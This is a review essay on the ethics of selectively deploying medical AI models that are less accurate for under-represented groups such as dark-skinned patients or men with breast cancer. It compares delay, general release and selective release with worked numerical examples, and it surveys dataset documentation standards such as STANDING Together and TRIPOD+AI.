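The second case is harder. In 2020, Google scientists published a model that identified 26 skin conditions about as well as dermatologists and better than general practitioners or nurses. In 2021, Google used the model in DermAssist, a phone app released in Europe to people of all skin tones. Only 46 of the model's 16,530 training cases and one of its 4,146 validation cases came from people with type VI skin, the darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale. Those 46 training cases average fewer than two per condition, and many conditions had none.

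Google said that it gathered more data before the launch but acknowledged that dermatology as a whole lacks images of dark skin. It has not tested the app in a prospective trial or published its accuracy in real use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore can't say whether DermAssist helped or harmed people with dark skin. Instead, they ask who should have had the app if it helped people with light skin and harmed people with dark skin.

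They would release the app only to light-skinned people while Google urgently collected more data. As with male breast cancer, melanoma is much rarer in the poorly covered group, with about 30 light-skinned patients in the United States for every dark-skinned one. But if the app helped both groups, they would favour releasing it to everyone, with separate accuracy figures for each group. For example, it might give dark-skinned users many false alarms but also send more of those with cancer to a specialist in time.

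The usual alternative to selective deployment is general release without close scrutiny. Dermatology Times reports that a European dermatology task force found 420 skin apps in 44 countries and raised concerns about their reliability, safety and inclusivity.

### What each option gains and loses

Suppose 10,000 patients a year could use a model. The training data cover 9,500 of them well, and the model gives these patients 2 more good outcomes per 1,000 than ordinary care does. The other 500 belong to a poorly covered group. The table shows the total change in good outcomes per year if the model gives this group 5 fewer good outcomes per 1,000 than ordinary care does, and if it gives them 1 more.

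| Option | Model harms the 500 | Model helps the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, for each year of waiting | 0 | 0 |
| General release | 19 − 2.5 = 16.5 | 19 + 0.5 = 19.5 |
| Selective deployment | 19 | 19 |

The choice between general and selective release depends on whether the model is better or worse for the 500 than the care they would otherwise get, not on whether it works equally well for everyone. In the right-hand column, the 500 gain half as much per person as the others, but they would lose that gain if they were excluded. However, 500 patients are far too few to tell a loss of 5 per 1,000 from a gain of 1 per 1,000.

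Vandersluis and Savulescu object to general release in the left-hand column because it makes the 500 worse off than if the model did not exist, and treats this harm as justified by other people's benefit. Their objection is not merely that 16.5 is less than 19. Selective deployment makes 9,500 people better off and, at least at first, nobody worse off.

### The conditions for excluding a group

Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that selective deployment is easiest to justify when five conditions hold. Excluding a group from the model's use must protect that group from harm. Good ordinary care must remain available to the group. They also want health systems to make that care cheaper and easier to reach, and to train doctors better in diagnosing diverse patients. It must be impossible to collect the missing data soon. The developer must tell the public why it has excluded the group. It must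 also have a plan to end the exclusion, which regulators should check.

DermAssist may well fail the condition about data. Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that Google was worth about $1.5 trillion and could presumably afford a representative sample. They assume, for the sake of argument, that money alone could not quickly solve the problem. But by their figures, about 3,000 dark-skinned Americans develop melanoma each year, and about 3,000 American men develop breast cancer. Both are rare in any one clinic, but ten years of pooled records might be enough to test a model, and perhaps to train one. A developer who says the data do not exist should have to show that it looked beyond its usual suppliers.

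They also limit their conclusion to diseases that are rare in the excluded group. Diabetes, by contrast, is more common among people with darker skin, so researchers have plenty of chances to collect data from them, and a model that left these patients out would be much harder to defend.

### When a less accurate model still helps

Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024), in *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, defend the general release of a program that is less accurate for a minority. The program, developed in Singapore, screens for diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist. It detected 100% of such cases in Chinese patients, 99.3% in Indian patients and 97.1% in Malay patients. Human graders may detect as few as 90%, so on these figures the program would improve detection for every group.

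The program could still widen an existing inequality. Malay people make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those referred to a specialist. Suppose this is because fewer of them attend screening, which the program would not change. Of 1,000 patients referred under the old system, 73 would be Malay and 927 would not. If detection rose from 90% to 97% for Malay patients and to 100% for everyone else, the program would refer about 79 Malay patients and 1,030 others. Six more Malay patients would see a specialist, but the Malay share of referrals would fall to 7.1%. Muyskens and colleagues accept this result because the Malay patients are better off in absolute terms.

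*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) uses a simplified version of the same example to explain how theories of justice disagree about such cases. A strict egalitarian objects to any model that increases inequality. A prioritarian cares most about the worst-off and can welcome the extra referrals. A sufficientarian cares only whether everyone receives good enough care. Muralidharan and colleagues propose ordinary care as the minimum standard. If doctors detect 90% of cases unaided, reasonable people can disagree about whether a model that detects 97% in a minority is unjust. If the model detects only 89%, using it on that group is unjust under all of these theories, and using it only on the others would be better.

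A floor is a practical rule, but it has to reflect the care the group actually gets. In the audit by Daneshjou and colleagues, dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, so their average accuracy across all skin tones would be too high a floor for dark-skinned patients.

The comparison should also cover the whole process of care. The Singapore program grades the images first, and people then review the ones it refers, because it raises many more false alarms than they do. If the reviewers can overrule the program and miss 10% of sick patients, independently of the program's misses, the two together will detect only about 0.97 × 0.90 = 87% of cases in Malay patients. That is below the floor, while the detection rate for Chinese patients would be exactly at it. The paper by Muyskens and colleagues does not address this possibility. It also describes the program and the graders as having roughly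 equal sensitivity, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of seven percentage points.

A different threshold can sometimes make a model good enough for a group. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer. Women tend to have less blood in their stool than men, so a single threshold misses more cancers in women. The UK uses 120 micrograms per gram for everyone. Sweden uses 80 for men and 40 for women, which has made detection more equal but sends more healthy women for a colonoscopy. Raising the men's threshold could also equalise detection, but only by missing more cancers in men.

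Abdulrahman and Trengove, both of GSK, recommend such adjustments when a test is known to underdiagnose a group, follow-up is low-risk and a clinician checks positive results. The model must also be able to rank the group's patients by risk. One of the skin models in the audit by Daneshjou and colleagues did no better than guessing on dark skin, so no cut-off would have made it useful for those patients.

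Publishing separate accuracy figures does not replace any of this. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) want to separate respect for patients' choices from the duties to benefit them and treat them justly. A dark-skinned user who reads that an app misses most melanomas on dark skin can make a better choice, but the app is no more useful to that person.

### Historic injustice and levelling down

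Critics can object that medicine has a history of mistreating dark-skinned patients but not men, and that this history may be one reason why the data are missing. Offering the benefits of AI to light-skinned patients first would then add to the disadvantage that dark-skinned patients already face.

Vandersluis and Savulescu first test this objection for consistency. Men of African descent are more likely than White men to develop breast cancer, so if no disadvantaged group may be made to wait, women should not have the breast cancer tool either. They consider this conclusion untenable. A critic could fairly reply that the objection applies only to gaps that injustice helped to cause, whereas data on men with breast cancer are scarce mainly because the disease is rare in men.

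Their better reply uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view, according to which benefits to worse-off people matter more, but not infinitely more. Suppose each good outcome gained or lost among the 500 counts w times as much as one among the 9,500. When the model harms the 500, the options are worth:

- general release: 19 − 2.5w
- selective deployment: 19
- delay: 0

Delay is never better than selective deployment, however large w is, because the 500 gain nothing while everyone waits. Someone who still prefers delay must either value equality for its own sake, which is open to the levelling-down objection, or believe that waiting will help the 500 later, which depends on how developers respond to incentives.

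*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* proposes a related test, under which better average outcomes are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already suffer structural injustice. This test rules out general release of a model that harms such a group, but not clearly selective deployment, which leaves the excluded group behind others but no worse off than before.

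Critics also compare selective deployment to turning people away from an emergency room because of their skin colour. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a hospital could immediately admit everyone by changing its policy, but a policy change cannot produce an accurate model when the data do not exist. They concede that the distinction is less clear when the data are missing because nobody made enough effort to reach the patients.

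Levelling down can also happen during training. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites research on medical images in which methods for equalising accuracy between groups lowered it for every group. One method did this for both men and women in the melanoma experiment by Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues. *OxEnsemble* instead recommends setting a minimum level of performance for the worst-served group. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) proposes adding a specialised component for each group and using it only where no group loses accuracy. Such methods may reduce the need to exclude anyone, but they can't learn much about a group with hardly any cases.

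### Weaker incentives to fill the gap

If a company can sell a version for the majority and promise the rest for later, it has less reason to collect data on minorities. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge this as a major practical problem. They want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan on time. They also see some advantages for the excluded group in going second. It avoids the mistakes of the first release, and proof that the model helps others makes it more urgent to fill the gap in the group's data.

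The calculation can include this effect. Suppose that a company forced to delay would fill the gap in two years, but would take six if it could sell to the majority immediately. Once the gap is filled, the 500 gain one good outcome a year, the same rate of 2 per 1,000 as everyone else. Under delay, the 9,500 lose two years of benefit, or 38 good outcomes, while the 500 benefit four years earlier and gain 4. Delay is the better policy only if a good outcome among the 500 counts at least 9.5 times as much as one among the 9,500.

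The result changes sharply if the excluded group is larger. If 3,000 of the 10,000 patients are excluded, delay means 28 fewer good outcomes for the others and 24 more for the excluded patients. A weight of about 1.2 on the excluded patients' outcomes is then enough to favour delay, and many people would give that much priority to a disadvantaged group. These numbers are invented, and Vandersluis and Savulescu offer no evidence on how much faster a company would work if it had to wait. A small company with nothing to sell might abandon the model.

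*Beyond Ethics* (2025) is more optimistic about the incentives, arguing that correcting bias often brings larger clinical gains than small further improvements for patients for whom models already work well. Its main example is the care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. The example is weak support because the remedy was to change the label the algorithm predicted rather than to add patients, and because *Beyond Ethics* presents a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues as an achieved result. It doesn't show that a company would profit from recruiting patients with a rare disease.

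### Groups that are hard to separate

Selective deployment requires someone to recognise the patients for whom the model should not be used. Sex is usually on record, but even the breast cancer tool may have other gaps, such as very young women and trans women. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, warn that the patients for whom a model fails may not fit the usual categories of age, sex or ethnicity. They would refer such patients to an expert clinician. Vandersluis co-wrote that paper, as did Mihaela van der Schaar, whose laboratory built the breast cancer tool.

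They also distinguish biological from social reasons for excluding a group from a model's use. Men's breast cancer differs biologically from women's, which is a reason to doubt that a model trained on women will work for men. Excluding a socially defined group may instead repeat the marginalisation that kept it out of the data. Both kinds of reason apply to dark skin, because pigment changes how a lesion looks in a photograph and the shortage of photographs has partly social causes.

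If nobody can reliably prevent the model from being used on the group, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delay. They doubt that existing automatic checks for unusual patients are reliable enough. In the example, delay would give up 19 good outcomes a year among the 9,500 to prevent 2.5 bad ones among the 500. A utilitarian would therefore release the model to everyone. On the priority view alone, delay makes sense only if outcomes among the 500 count at least 7.6 times as much as those among the 9,500. Yet in the breast cancer case, one of Vandersluis and Savulescu's main arguments against delay was the size of the majority's benefit. Their two positions are consistent if harming people is much worse than failing to help them, and they appeal to ethical traditions that hold this.

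### Groups that may never be included

Some groups are too small for any developer to cover. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that these patients may never benefit from AI, and say the main danger for them is that the model will be used on them by accident. For larger groups, they want developers to keep collecting data even when each additional patient's data costs more to collect than that of a patient from the majority. They think more spending is justified for more disadvantaged groups.

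Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, replies that permanent exclusion may become harmful over time. Patients with rare diseases would still depend on human experts, whose skills may decline as AI takes over the care of everyone else. Natali (2025) describes how this could happen. Doctors in training learn by working through increasingly difficult cases under supervision, and they may miss that practice if an AI system supplies the answers. For example, an oncologist who has relied on AI for every woman with breast cancer may be poorly prepared to treat the occasional male patient.

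This weakens the premise that excluded patients lose nothing, which is true on the day of release but may not be true ten years later. However, general release could erode doctors' skills in the same way, so the objection is mainly a reason to protect doctors' training. Feldblyum Le Blevennec regards preserving human expertise as essential to using these systems ethically.

### Whether early results can support any policy

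All of these arguments depend on somebody knowing which groups the model helps. Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues doubt that anybody does in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, a reply to Goetz and colleagues. Developers usually test a model first under conditions that suit it, so it is premature to use the model even in a subgroup where it did well at that stage. Requiring equal performance before release relies on the same flawed measurements. Gallifant and colleagues also see it as a worrying sign if a model already fails for some patients under favourable conditions.

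Their doubt is well founded. The skin models that Daneshjou and colleagues audited fell far short of their original results even on light skin, which was supposed to be well covered. *Beyond Ethics* cites a sepsis prediction model whose vendor reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. If the 9,500 patients in the example gain nothing, selective deployment is no better than delay. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that nobody has proved DermAssist has large benefits, even for light-skinned users.

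Gallifant and colleagues recommend silent evaluation, in which a hospital runs the model on its current patients without letting the results affect their care. Researchers can then compare the predictions with what happens, without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. The evaluation can include groups that the developer intends to exclude. Silent evaluation can't show whether the model would improve doctors' decisions, because they don't see its output. It also delays the use of a model that works, though usually by much less than waiting for equal performance in every group would.

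### The myth of generalisability

Evidence from one hospital may be enough to use a model in that hospital. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, criticise the demand that a model work everywhere. Many medical journals require tests on patients from elsewhere, and companies like to sell one product to many hospitals. Futoma and colleagues argue that this demand often produces models that are mediocre at many sites instead of very good at one.

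Futoma and colleagues imagine a model that identifies patients at high risk of a contagious bowel infection. A prospective study at hospital A, a large specialist centre, finds that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts it and gets poor results, because the model learned from patients treated under hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use and hospital B has no such programme. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using the model.

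This is selective deployment by place. It fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models outperformed clinicians only in the country or city where developers had built them. Hospital A still has to understand why the model works, because the model will need an update if the antibiotic programme ends. The model must also keep working on the hospital's new patients. Futoma and colleagues call this temporal generalisability and treat it as the minimum for any clinical use.

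However, good overall results at hospital A don't show that the model works for each group of patients there. At a hospital with few dark-skinned patients, a model could perform very well on average and still fail those patients. Hospital B also needs another solution. It can use hospital A's methods to train a model on its own records if it has enough, but many rural hospitals don't.

Leo Anthony Celi, the MIT researcher who encourages people to work with local data, is an author of both this paper and the reply by Gallifant and colleagues. The two pieces are compatible. A model does not have to work everywhere, but a hospital needs evidence from its own patients that the model works there.

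### "Refined exclusion" and decisions after release

Vandersluis and Savulescu mostly discuss a decision that a developer makes before release. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) focuses more on what hospitals do before and after they buy a model. Refined exclusion is a type of failure, not a policy of excluding patients. It has four parts: the data cover a group poorly, average results hide the problem, errors or uncertainty are concentrated in that group, and nobody responsible acts on it. An openly selective release could remedy this failure.

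Lee and colleagues propose that hospitals review a model at several points, including purchase, local testing and every update. At each one, a named person or committee would choose among four actions:

1. proceed
2. enrich the data or validate the model further
3. restrict its use or add safeguards
4. pause or retire it

Their example is a hospital considering a program to find urgent abnormalities on chest X-rays. If local tests include too few patients from some group, the committee records that the evidence is missing and does not assume that the program is safe for that group. It might ask radiologists to check those patients' X-rays more closely, or require human review of where the program places them in the queue. After release, one severe error or a cluster of similar ones would trigger a formal review, even before anyone had proved that the program was the cause.

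This middle ground is useful because extra human review can protect a group without withholding the model from it. Reviewing updates separately is also sensible, since a new version may be more accurate on average but worse for a small group. But nobody has yet tested the framework in a hospital, and Lee and colleagues give no numerical limit for unacceptable errors. They say the limit should depend on the model's use and the harm it could do. The framework also doesn't settle whether a smaller benefit for one group is morally acceptable, so a committee choosing between "proceed" and "restrict" still needs a view on that.

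### A decision procedure

Vandersluis and Savulescu end with a flow chart for choosing among their three options. The procedure below keeps their main questions and adds the local testing, adjusted cut-offs and later reviews that other writers recommend. A hospital or developer would go through steps 2 to 6 for each poorly covered group.

| Step | If yes | If no | What is contested |
|---|---|---|---|
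| 1. Does evidence from current patients show that the model improves on ordinary care for well-covered groups? | Go to step 2 | Delay and keep testing | How much evidence is enough, and whether silent evaluation can provide it |
| 2. Is the poorly covered group better off with the model than with the care it really gets? | Release to this group too, with its own accuracy figures | Go to step 3 | Whether a wider gap between groups is wrong even when both gain |
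| 3. Would a different cut-off or extra human review make the model helpful to this group? | Release with that change | Go to step 4 | Whether cut-offs should ever differ by race |
| 4. Can staff reliably keep the model from being used on this group? | Go to step 5 | Delay | Whether a large benefit to the majority can justify harm to a few |
| 5. Will the group continue to have good ordinary care? | Go to step 6 | Secure that care first | How to protect doctors' skills over many years |
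| 6. Is it impossible to collect the missing data soon? | Release selectively, with public reasons and a plan to end the exclusion | Delay briefly, or release selectively with a binding deadline | Whether delay really makes developers collect data faster |
| 7. After release, do errors in every group stay within limits set in advance? | Proceed | Restrict, pause or retire the model | Where to set the limits |

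For many small groups, nobody will know the answer at step 2. Treating this as a "no" protects patients from an untested model and is a reasonable default where they can see a competent doctor. Patients without that option may get no diagnosis at all if they are excluded, and even a mediocre model might be an improvement. A hospital serving such patients has a strong reason to test the model on the group before deciding to exclude anyone.

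## How to document a gap

A developer that releases a model for only some groups has to tell hospitals which patients it left out and why. A useful disclosure gives the number of patients in each group, the model's performance for each group with a margin of error, the reason for any gap, what users should do about it, who is responsible for it, and when it will be reviewed. A general warning such as "this model may not generalise to all populations" doesn't help a doctor decide whether to use the model on a particular patient, because it is true of every clinical model.

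The disclosure needs at least three writers, because no single person knows all of this. The curator, who assembled the dataset, knows how patients got into it and which ones dropped out. The developer knows which cases it used to train and test the model, and how the model performed. The hospital knows its own patients and which of its staff can act on a warning.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

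The most detailed guidance for curators and developers is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations that Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024. Eighteen are for curators and cover dataset documentation. The other 11 are for "data users", meaning anyone who uses a dataset to build, test or monitor a model. This includes developers and hospitals that test a model on their own records, although the recommendations have no separate part for hospitals.

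The organisers used a Delphi process, in which a panel votes on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise them in response to comments. They started with 30 draft items, based on a survey and a review of existing standards. In autumn 2022, 194 people from 25 countries completed the first online round. The second round had 106 participants, and the third, which dealt with a single late proposal, had 71. Twenty-six people then met in Birmingham for two days in June 2023, where they dropped three items and added one.

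The online rounds did little to narrow the list. An item failed only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and none failed. The meeting was stricter, requiring 70% of the votes to keep an item and further discussion if 10% or more abstained. Alderman and colleagues concede that tired respondents may have accepted items without much thought, and that working mostly online and in English excluded some people. The process shows what a broad group of experts and patients wants to read about a dataset, but it did not test whether having that information makes patients safer.

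### What curators should write

Curators should list the groups in the dataset, explain why they chose those groups, and name any group they know to be missing, with the reason. The reason determines what curators and developers should do next. A collection of children's X-rays excludes adults by design, so nobody needs to fix that gap. But if a clinical trial dataset has few people with impaired mobility because they struggled to attend the eligibility appointment, the curator could recruit differently, and a developer should not assume that the model will work for that group.

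Curators should also report how many patients are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" instead of a demographic group, and explain why if they can. They should state whether patients, staff or a program supplied the answer. These details would have helped with TMED-2, the heart-ultrasound dataset in which most of the patients listed as "Other" turned out to be Asian or to have no recorded race.

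For other missing data, such as test results, the recommendations are to report the proportion missing, the causes and any differences between groups, which an overall figure can conceal. Alderman and colleagues give poverty as a possible cause, since patients who can't afford the journey to hospital miss appointments. Curators should also explain how they filled any blanks and, ideally, supply the original data.

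The item on measurement bias uses pulse oximeters as its example. Curators should name the device and software behind each variable and describe any known differences between groups in average error and uncertainty. Developers need both because a model can learn to correct the average error but not the uncertainty.

Under a similar item, curators should point out labels with a high risk of bias, including substitutes such as the cost of care used in place of the need for care. Under another, they should list any uses of the dataset that people should avoid.

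### What developers should write

The most important thing for developers to document is how well their data match the intended-use population. Before testing, they should identify groups for whom the model might work badly or do harm, include those groups in the data where possible, and disclose any they leave out. They should then explain why a group is under-represented and how they plan to limit the consequences.

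Developers should report performance for each of these groups with a measure of uncertainty, and compare it with performance in the other groups and overall. If they have no data on a group, they should explain that they could not calculate a result. They should also look for poor performance in groups where they did not expect it. The last of the 29 items requires them to state the resulting clinical risks and document how they will monitor, manage and reduce them.

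When a curator is unsure whether a limitation exists or matters, "the presumption should be towards disclosure and discussion". This is a sensible rule because curators can't foresee every use of their data. Missing skin tones may not matter for a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, but they matter a great deal for one trained on oximeter readings. Developers should likewise report limitations that seem minor for the intended use.

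A developer can follow the rule by listing 40 limitations in no particular order, but a busy doctor will probably miss the most important one. The recommendations include a plain-language summary of the dataset but no ranking of its faults. A better disclosure would begin with the limitations that affect which patients the model should be used for and put the rest in an appendix.

Alderman and colleagues ask for a reflective statement on each item, rather than a checklist of yes-or-no answers, and an explanation wherever a curator or developer can't meet an item. They also want readers to treat missing documentation as a limitation in itself. Otherwise, a curator who discloses a gap looks worse than one who never checked for one.

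### Datasheets, model cards and reporting guidelines

STANDING Together specifies what to disclose but not the form of the document, for which several templates already exist. One is the datasheet, a set of questions and answers about a dataset. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reproduces one of its questions, which is whether there are obvious tasks for which people should not use the data. In 2022, a team at Google published the Healthsheet, an 83-question adaptation of the datasheet for medicine.

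*Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five documentation templates with the STANDING Together recommendations for curators, which it broke down into 51 pieces of information. The Healthsheet covered 29, more than any other template, while the Data Card covered only 16. Thirteen pieces appeared in none of the five templates, including attempts to reduce bias and the bias that labelling can introduce. A curator who completes a Healthsheet therefore still has to add a good deal about gaps.

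According to *TechOps* (2025), which offers templates for technical documentation, a model card describes the finished model's intended use, performance and limitations. Developers need one as well as a datasheet because two models trained on the same dataset can differ in sensitivity and calibration for the same group.

A participant flow diagram starts with everyone who could have been in a study and shows how many remain after each stage. If it counts each demographic group separately, it also shows whether a group is small because few such patients came to the hospital or because the researchers lost them at a later stage. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test models to predict a diagnosis or outcome, has an item on participant flow. The item covers the numbers of participants with and without the outcome and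 suggests a diagram. It does not include a separate count for each demographic group at each stage, which someone investigating a coverage gap would need.

Under other TRIPOD+AI items, researchers should describe known health inequalities between groups, explain how representative their data are, and state whether they cleaned the data and assessed outcomes in the same way for every group. They should also report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups and discuss how an unrepresentative sample could affect the results. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting, not quality, so a paper can comply fully while reporting that its model performs poorly for half of patients.

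*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader guideline that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on. Its 30 practices cover a model's whole life, from design to monitoring, under six principles that include fairness and traceability. The experts rated each practice separately for research prototypes and for tools meant for patients, because the latter need higher standards. An early draft called for "diverse, heterogeneous data", but many of the experts found "heterogeneous" too ambiguous, so the final wording is "representative data". "Representative" is also ambiguous, so a developer who claims to have representative data should still give the counts.

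### A disclosure for an invented skin-lesion model

Suppose a developer has built a model that helps skin clinics decide which lesions to biopsy. It is intended for all adults who attend such clinics. The photographs come from two hospitals that biopsied 13,500 patients between 2018 and 2024. The curator's flow table groups patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, from I (palest) to VI (darkest).

| Stage | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI | Type not recorded |
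|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a biopsy | 9,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Agreed to share a photograph | 7,200 | 1,750 | 300 | 900 |
| Photograph was usable | 6,500 | 1,500 | 210 | 750 |
| Had skin cancer | 1,300 | 225 | 14 | 120 |

The dataset included 72% of the eligible patients with types I–II but only 42% of those with types V–VI. A smaller share of patients with types V–VI agreed to take part (60% versus 80%), and a larger share of their photographs were unusable (30% versus 10%).

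The developer trained the model on four fifths of these patients and tested it on the rest. Before the test, it decided that the model would pass in a group only if the whole 95% interval for sensitivity was above 85%.

| Skin type | Cancers in training data | Cancers found in test | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 1,040 | 234 of 260 | 90% (86–93%) | 80% (77–82%) |
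| III–IV | 180 | 38 of 45 | 84% (71–92%) | 78% (73–83%) |
| V–VI | 11 | 2 of 3 | 67% (21–94%) | 69% (54–81%) |
| Not recorded | 96 | 20 of 24 | 83% (64–93%) | 78% (70–84%) |

Only types I–II pass. The result for types III–IV is compatible with a model that works equally well for them, but also with one that misses more than a quarter of their cancers. The result for types V–VI is compatible with almost any detection rate. Across all groups, the model found 294 of 332 cancers (89%). A developer could publish only that figure, with a warning that the model "may not generalise to all populations", without saying anything false.

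A fuller statement might read as follows.

| Part | Wording | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the data | "Of 8,960 patients, 210 have skin of types V–VI, and 14 of those had cancer. We do not know the skin type of 750 patients (8%)." | Curator |
| Reason for the gap | "Fewer patients with types V–VI agreed to share photographs. We also discarded 30% of their photographs, mostly because our camera settings left them too dark." | Curator |
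| Performance | "The model found 2 of 3 cancers in types V–VI. This is too few to show whether it works." | Developer |
| Consequence for use | "Do not use the model on types V–VI. For types III–IV, a dermatologist must examine every lesion that the model classifies as harmless. Record the patient's skin type before using the model." | Developer, with the hospital's agreement |
| Responsible people | "The developer's head of clinical safety will obtain more test photographs. This clinic's lead dermatologist will make sure that excluded patients get a full examination." | Developer and hospital |
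| Review | "1 June 2027, or earlier if the model or the clinic's camera changes." | Developer and hospital |

In practice, the documentation would name the people responsible. The instruction to record skin type is easy to forget, but without it a clinic like these two would not know whether the limits applied to about one patient in nine.

The flow table also helps the developer plan. If the hospitals had kept every patient, and cancer was as common in the patients they actually lost as in those they kept, the 500 patients with types V–VI would have supplied about 33 cancers in seven years. At that rate, the two hospitals would need about 21 years to collect 100. Better consent procedures and camera settings are worth having, but they can't close this gap without photographs from other hospitals, and the statement should not promise that they will.

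### How fully datasets and papers meet these standards

Very few public health datasets come with such a document. Heinke and colleagues searched research papers and GitHub in 2024 and found only 18 uses of the five templates for health datasets, 11 of them datasheets. They could have missed documents that companies and hospitals keep private. Citing a template is much more common than using it. Of 1,332 analysable papers that cited the original datasheet proposal, only 64 contained or mentioned an actual datasheet.

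Part of the explanation is the work involved. Heinke and colleagues prepared a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset, which took more than 15 people over two months, and they know of no career or funding reward for doing so. They also surveyed 29 people who produce or use health data. Users rated the templates useful or very useful in 82% of their ratings. Producers were less enthusiastic, and rated the templates difficult to prepare in a quarter of theirs. The survey is too small to prove much, but it suggests that the people who do the work are often not the ones who benefit.

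Many specialists may not know which templates exist. *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025), which proposes a new one, reports finding no approach adapted to clinical or medical research data, although the Healthsheet had been available for almost three years. Newer examples of good practice include *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, a published datasheet for a collection of eye scans.

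Even basic facts about datasets are often missing. Erdman and colleagues found no patient ages for 22 of the 62 public datasets cited at a medical imaging conference. In the imaging competitions that Reinke and colleagues studied, organisers reported age for only 26% of tasks, and the image labellers' expertise was unclear for 27%.

Gaps in documentation also spread from one study to the next. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* scored 28 collections of cervical cell images on whether they reported 16 details of preparation, scanning and labelling. The average score was 11.4. SIPaKMeD, one of the most widely used collections, scored only 8 and did not state the magnification of its scans, so every team that trains or tests a model on it has the same gap. The experiments with skin images suggest that such details can matter as much as demographic ones.

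*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) examined 1.1 million public skin images, many with no record of skin type, age or gender. The researchers used software to estimate the missing values and got results similar to those for the labelled images, with few patients of skin types V–VI and only 3.0% children. They concluded that the unlabelled images are not substantially more diverse than the labelled ones. That is probably right, but software trained on the labelled images could reproduce their imbalance, so its estimates are a poor substitute for recorded values.

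### Counts without results

Papers report patients' demographics much more often than the model's performance in each demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 (72%) gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race, but only 77 (14%) also gave the model's performance in those groups. Eight studies gave both for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report performance by group, and manufacturer sponsorship made no clear difference.

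Walston and colleagues also calculate how much an overall figure can conceal. If a group supplies a share x of the sick patients, the lowest sensitivity it could have is

minimum = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x

Sensitivity for a group is at its minimum when every missed patient belongs to that group. Across 27 studies of Lunit's chest X-ray program, sensitivity averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of patients. At that sensitivity, the program would miss 160 of 1,000 sick patients. If 470 of them were women and all 160 missed patients were women, the program would have found 310 of the women, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the sick patients, the minimum is zero, because the group has 140 patients and the program misses 160.

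The calculation uses a hypothetical case, in which the program misses only women, to show how little an overall result guarantees, particularly for small groups. It also shows why papers should count sick patients by group. Walston and colleagues used women's share of all patients, which gives the right answer only if men and women were equally likely to be sick.

Skin research has the same problem. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of 37 earlier reviews, cites one in which only one of 114 studies reported performance across all skin types. Another review found 22 studies in which at least 10% of patients in the training data had darker skin, but none gave results by skin type. Those researchers had done the difficult work of finding the patients but left out the analysis that would have made it useful to a doctor.

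*Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) found that 96 of 268 papers (36%) reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, and 43 (16%) acknowledged a limitation concerning it. The share reporting it was 46% in the second half of 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in the first half of 2023. Among papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, reporting of race rose from 11% in 2020 to 72% in 2021, then fell to 18%. One possible explanation is that attention to the subject faded after new guidance appeared in 2020 and 2021, but the yearly samples are small and the study did not test this.

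### Why compliance scores disagree

Reviews that score papers against TRIPOD+AI get very different results. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, found that machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the items on average. Nearly all the studies dated from 2020 and 2021, before the checklist existed, so this figure is a baseline and can't be used to judge the checklist. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, which covers oesophageal cancer, reports a median of 65% across 30 studies. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* found high compliance, including consistent reporting of participant flow.

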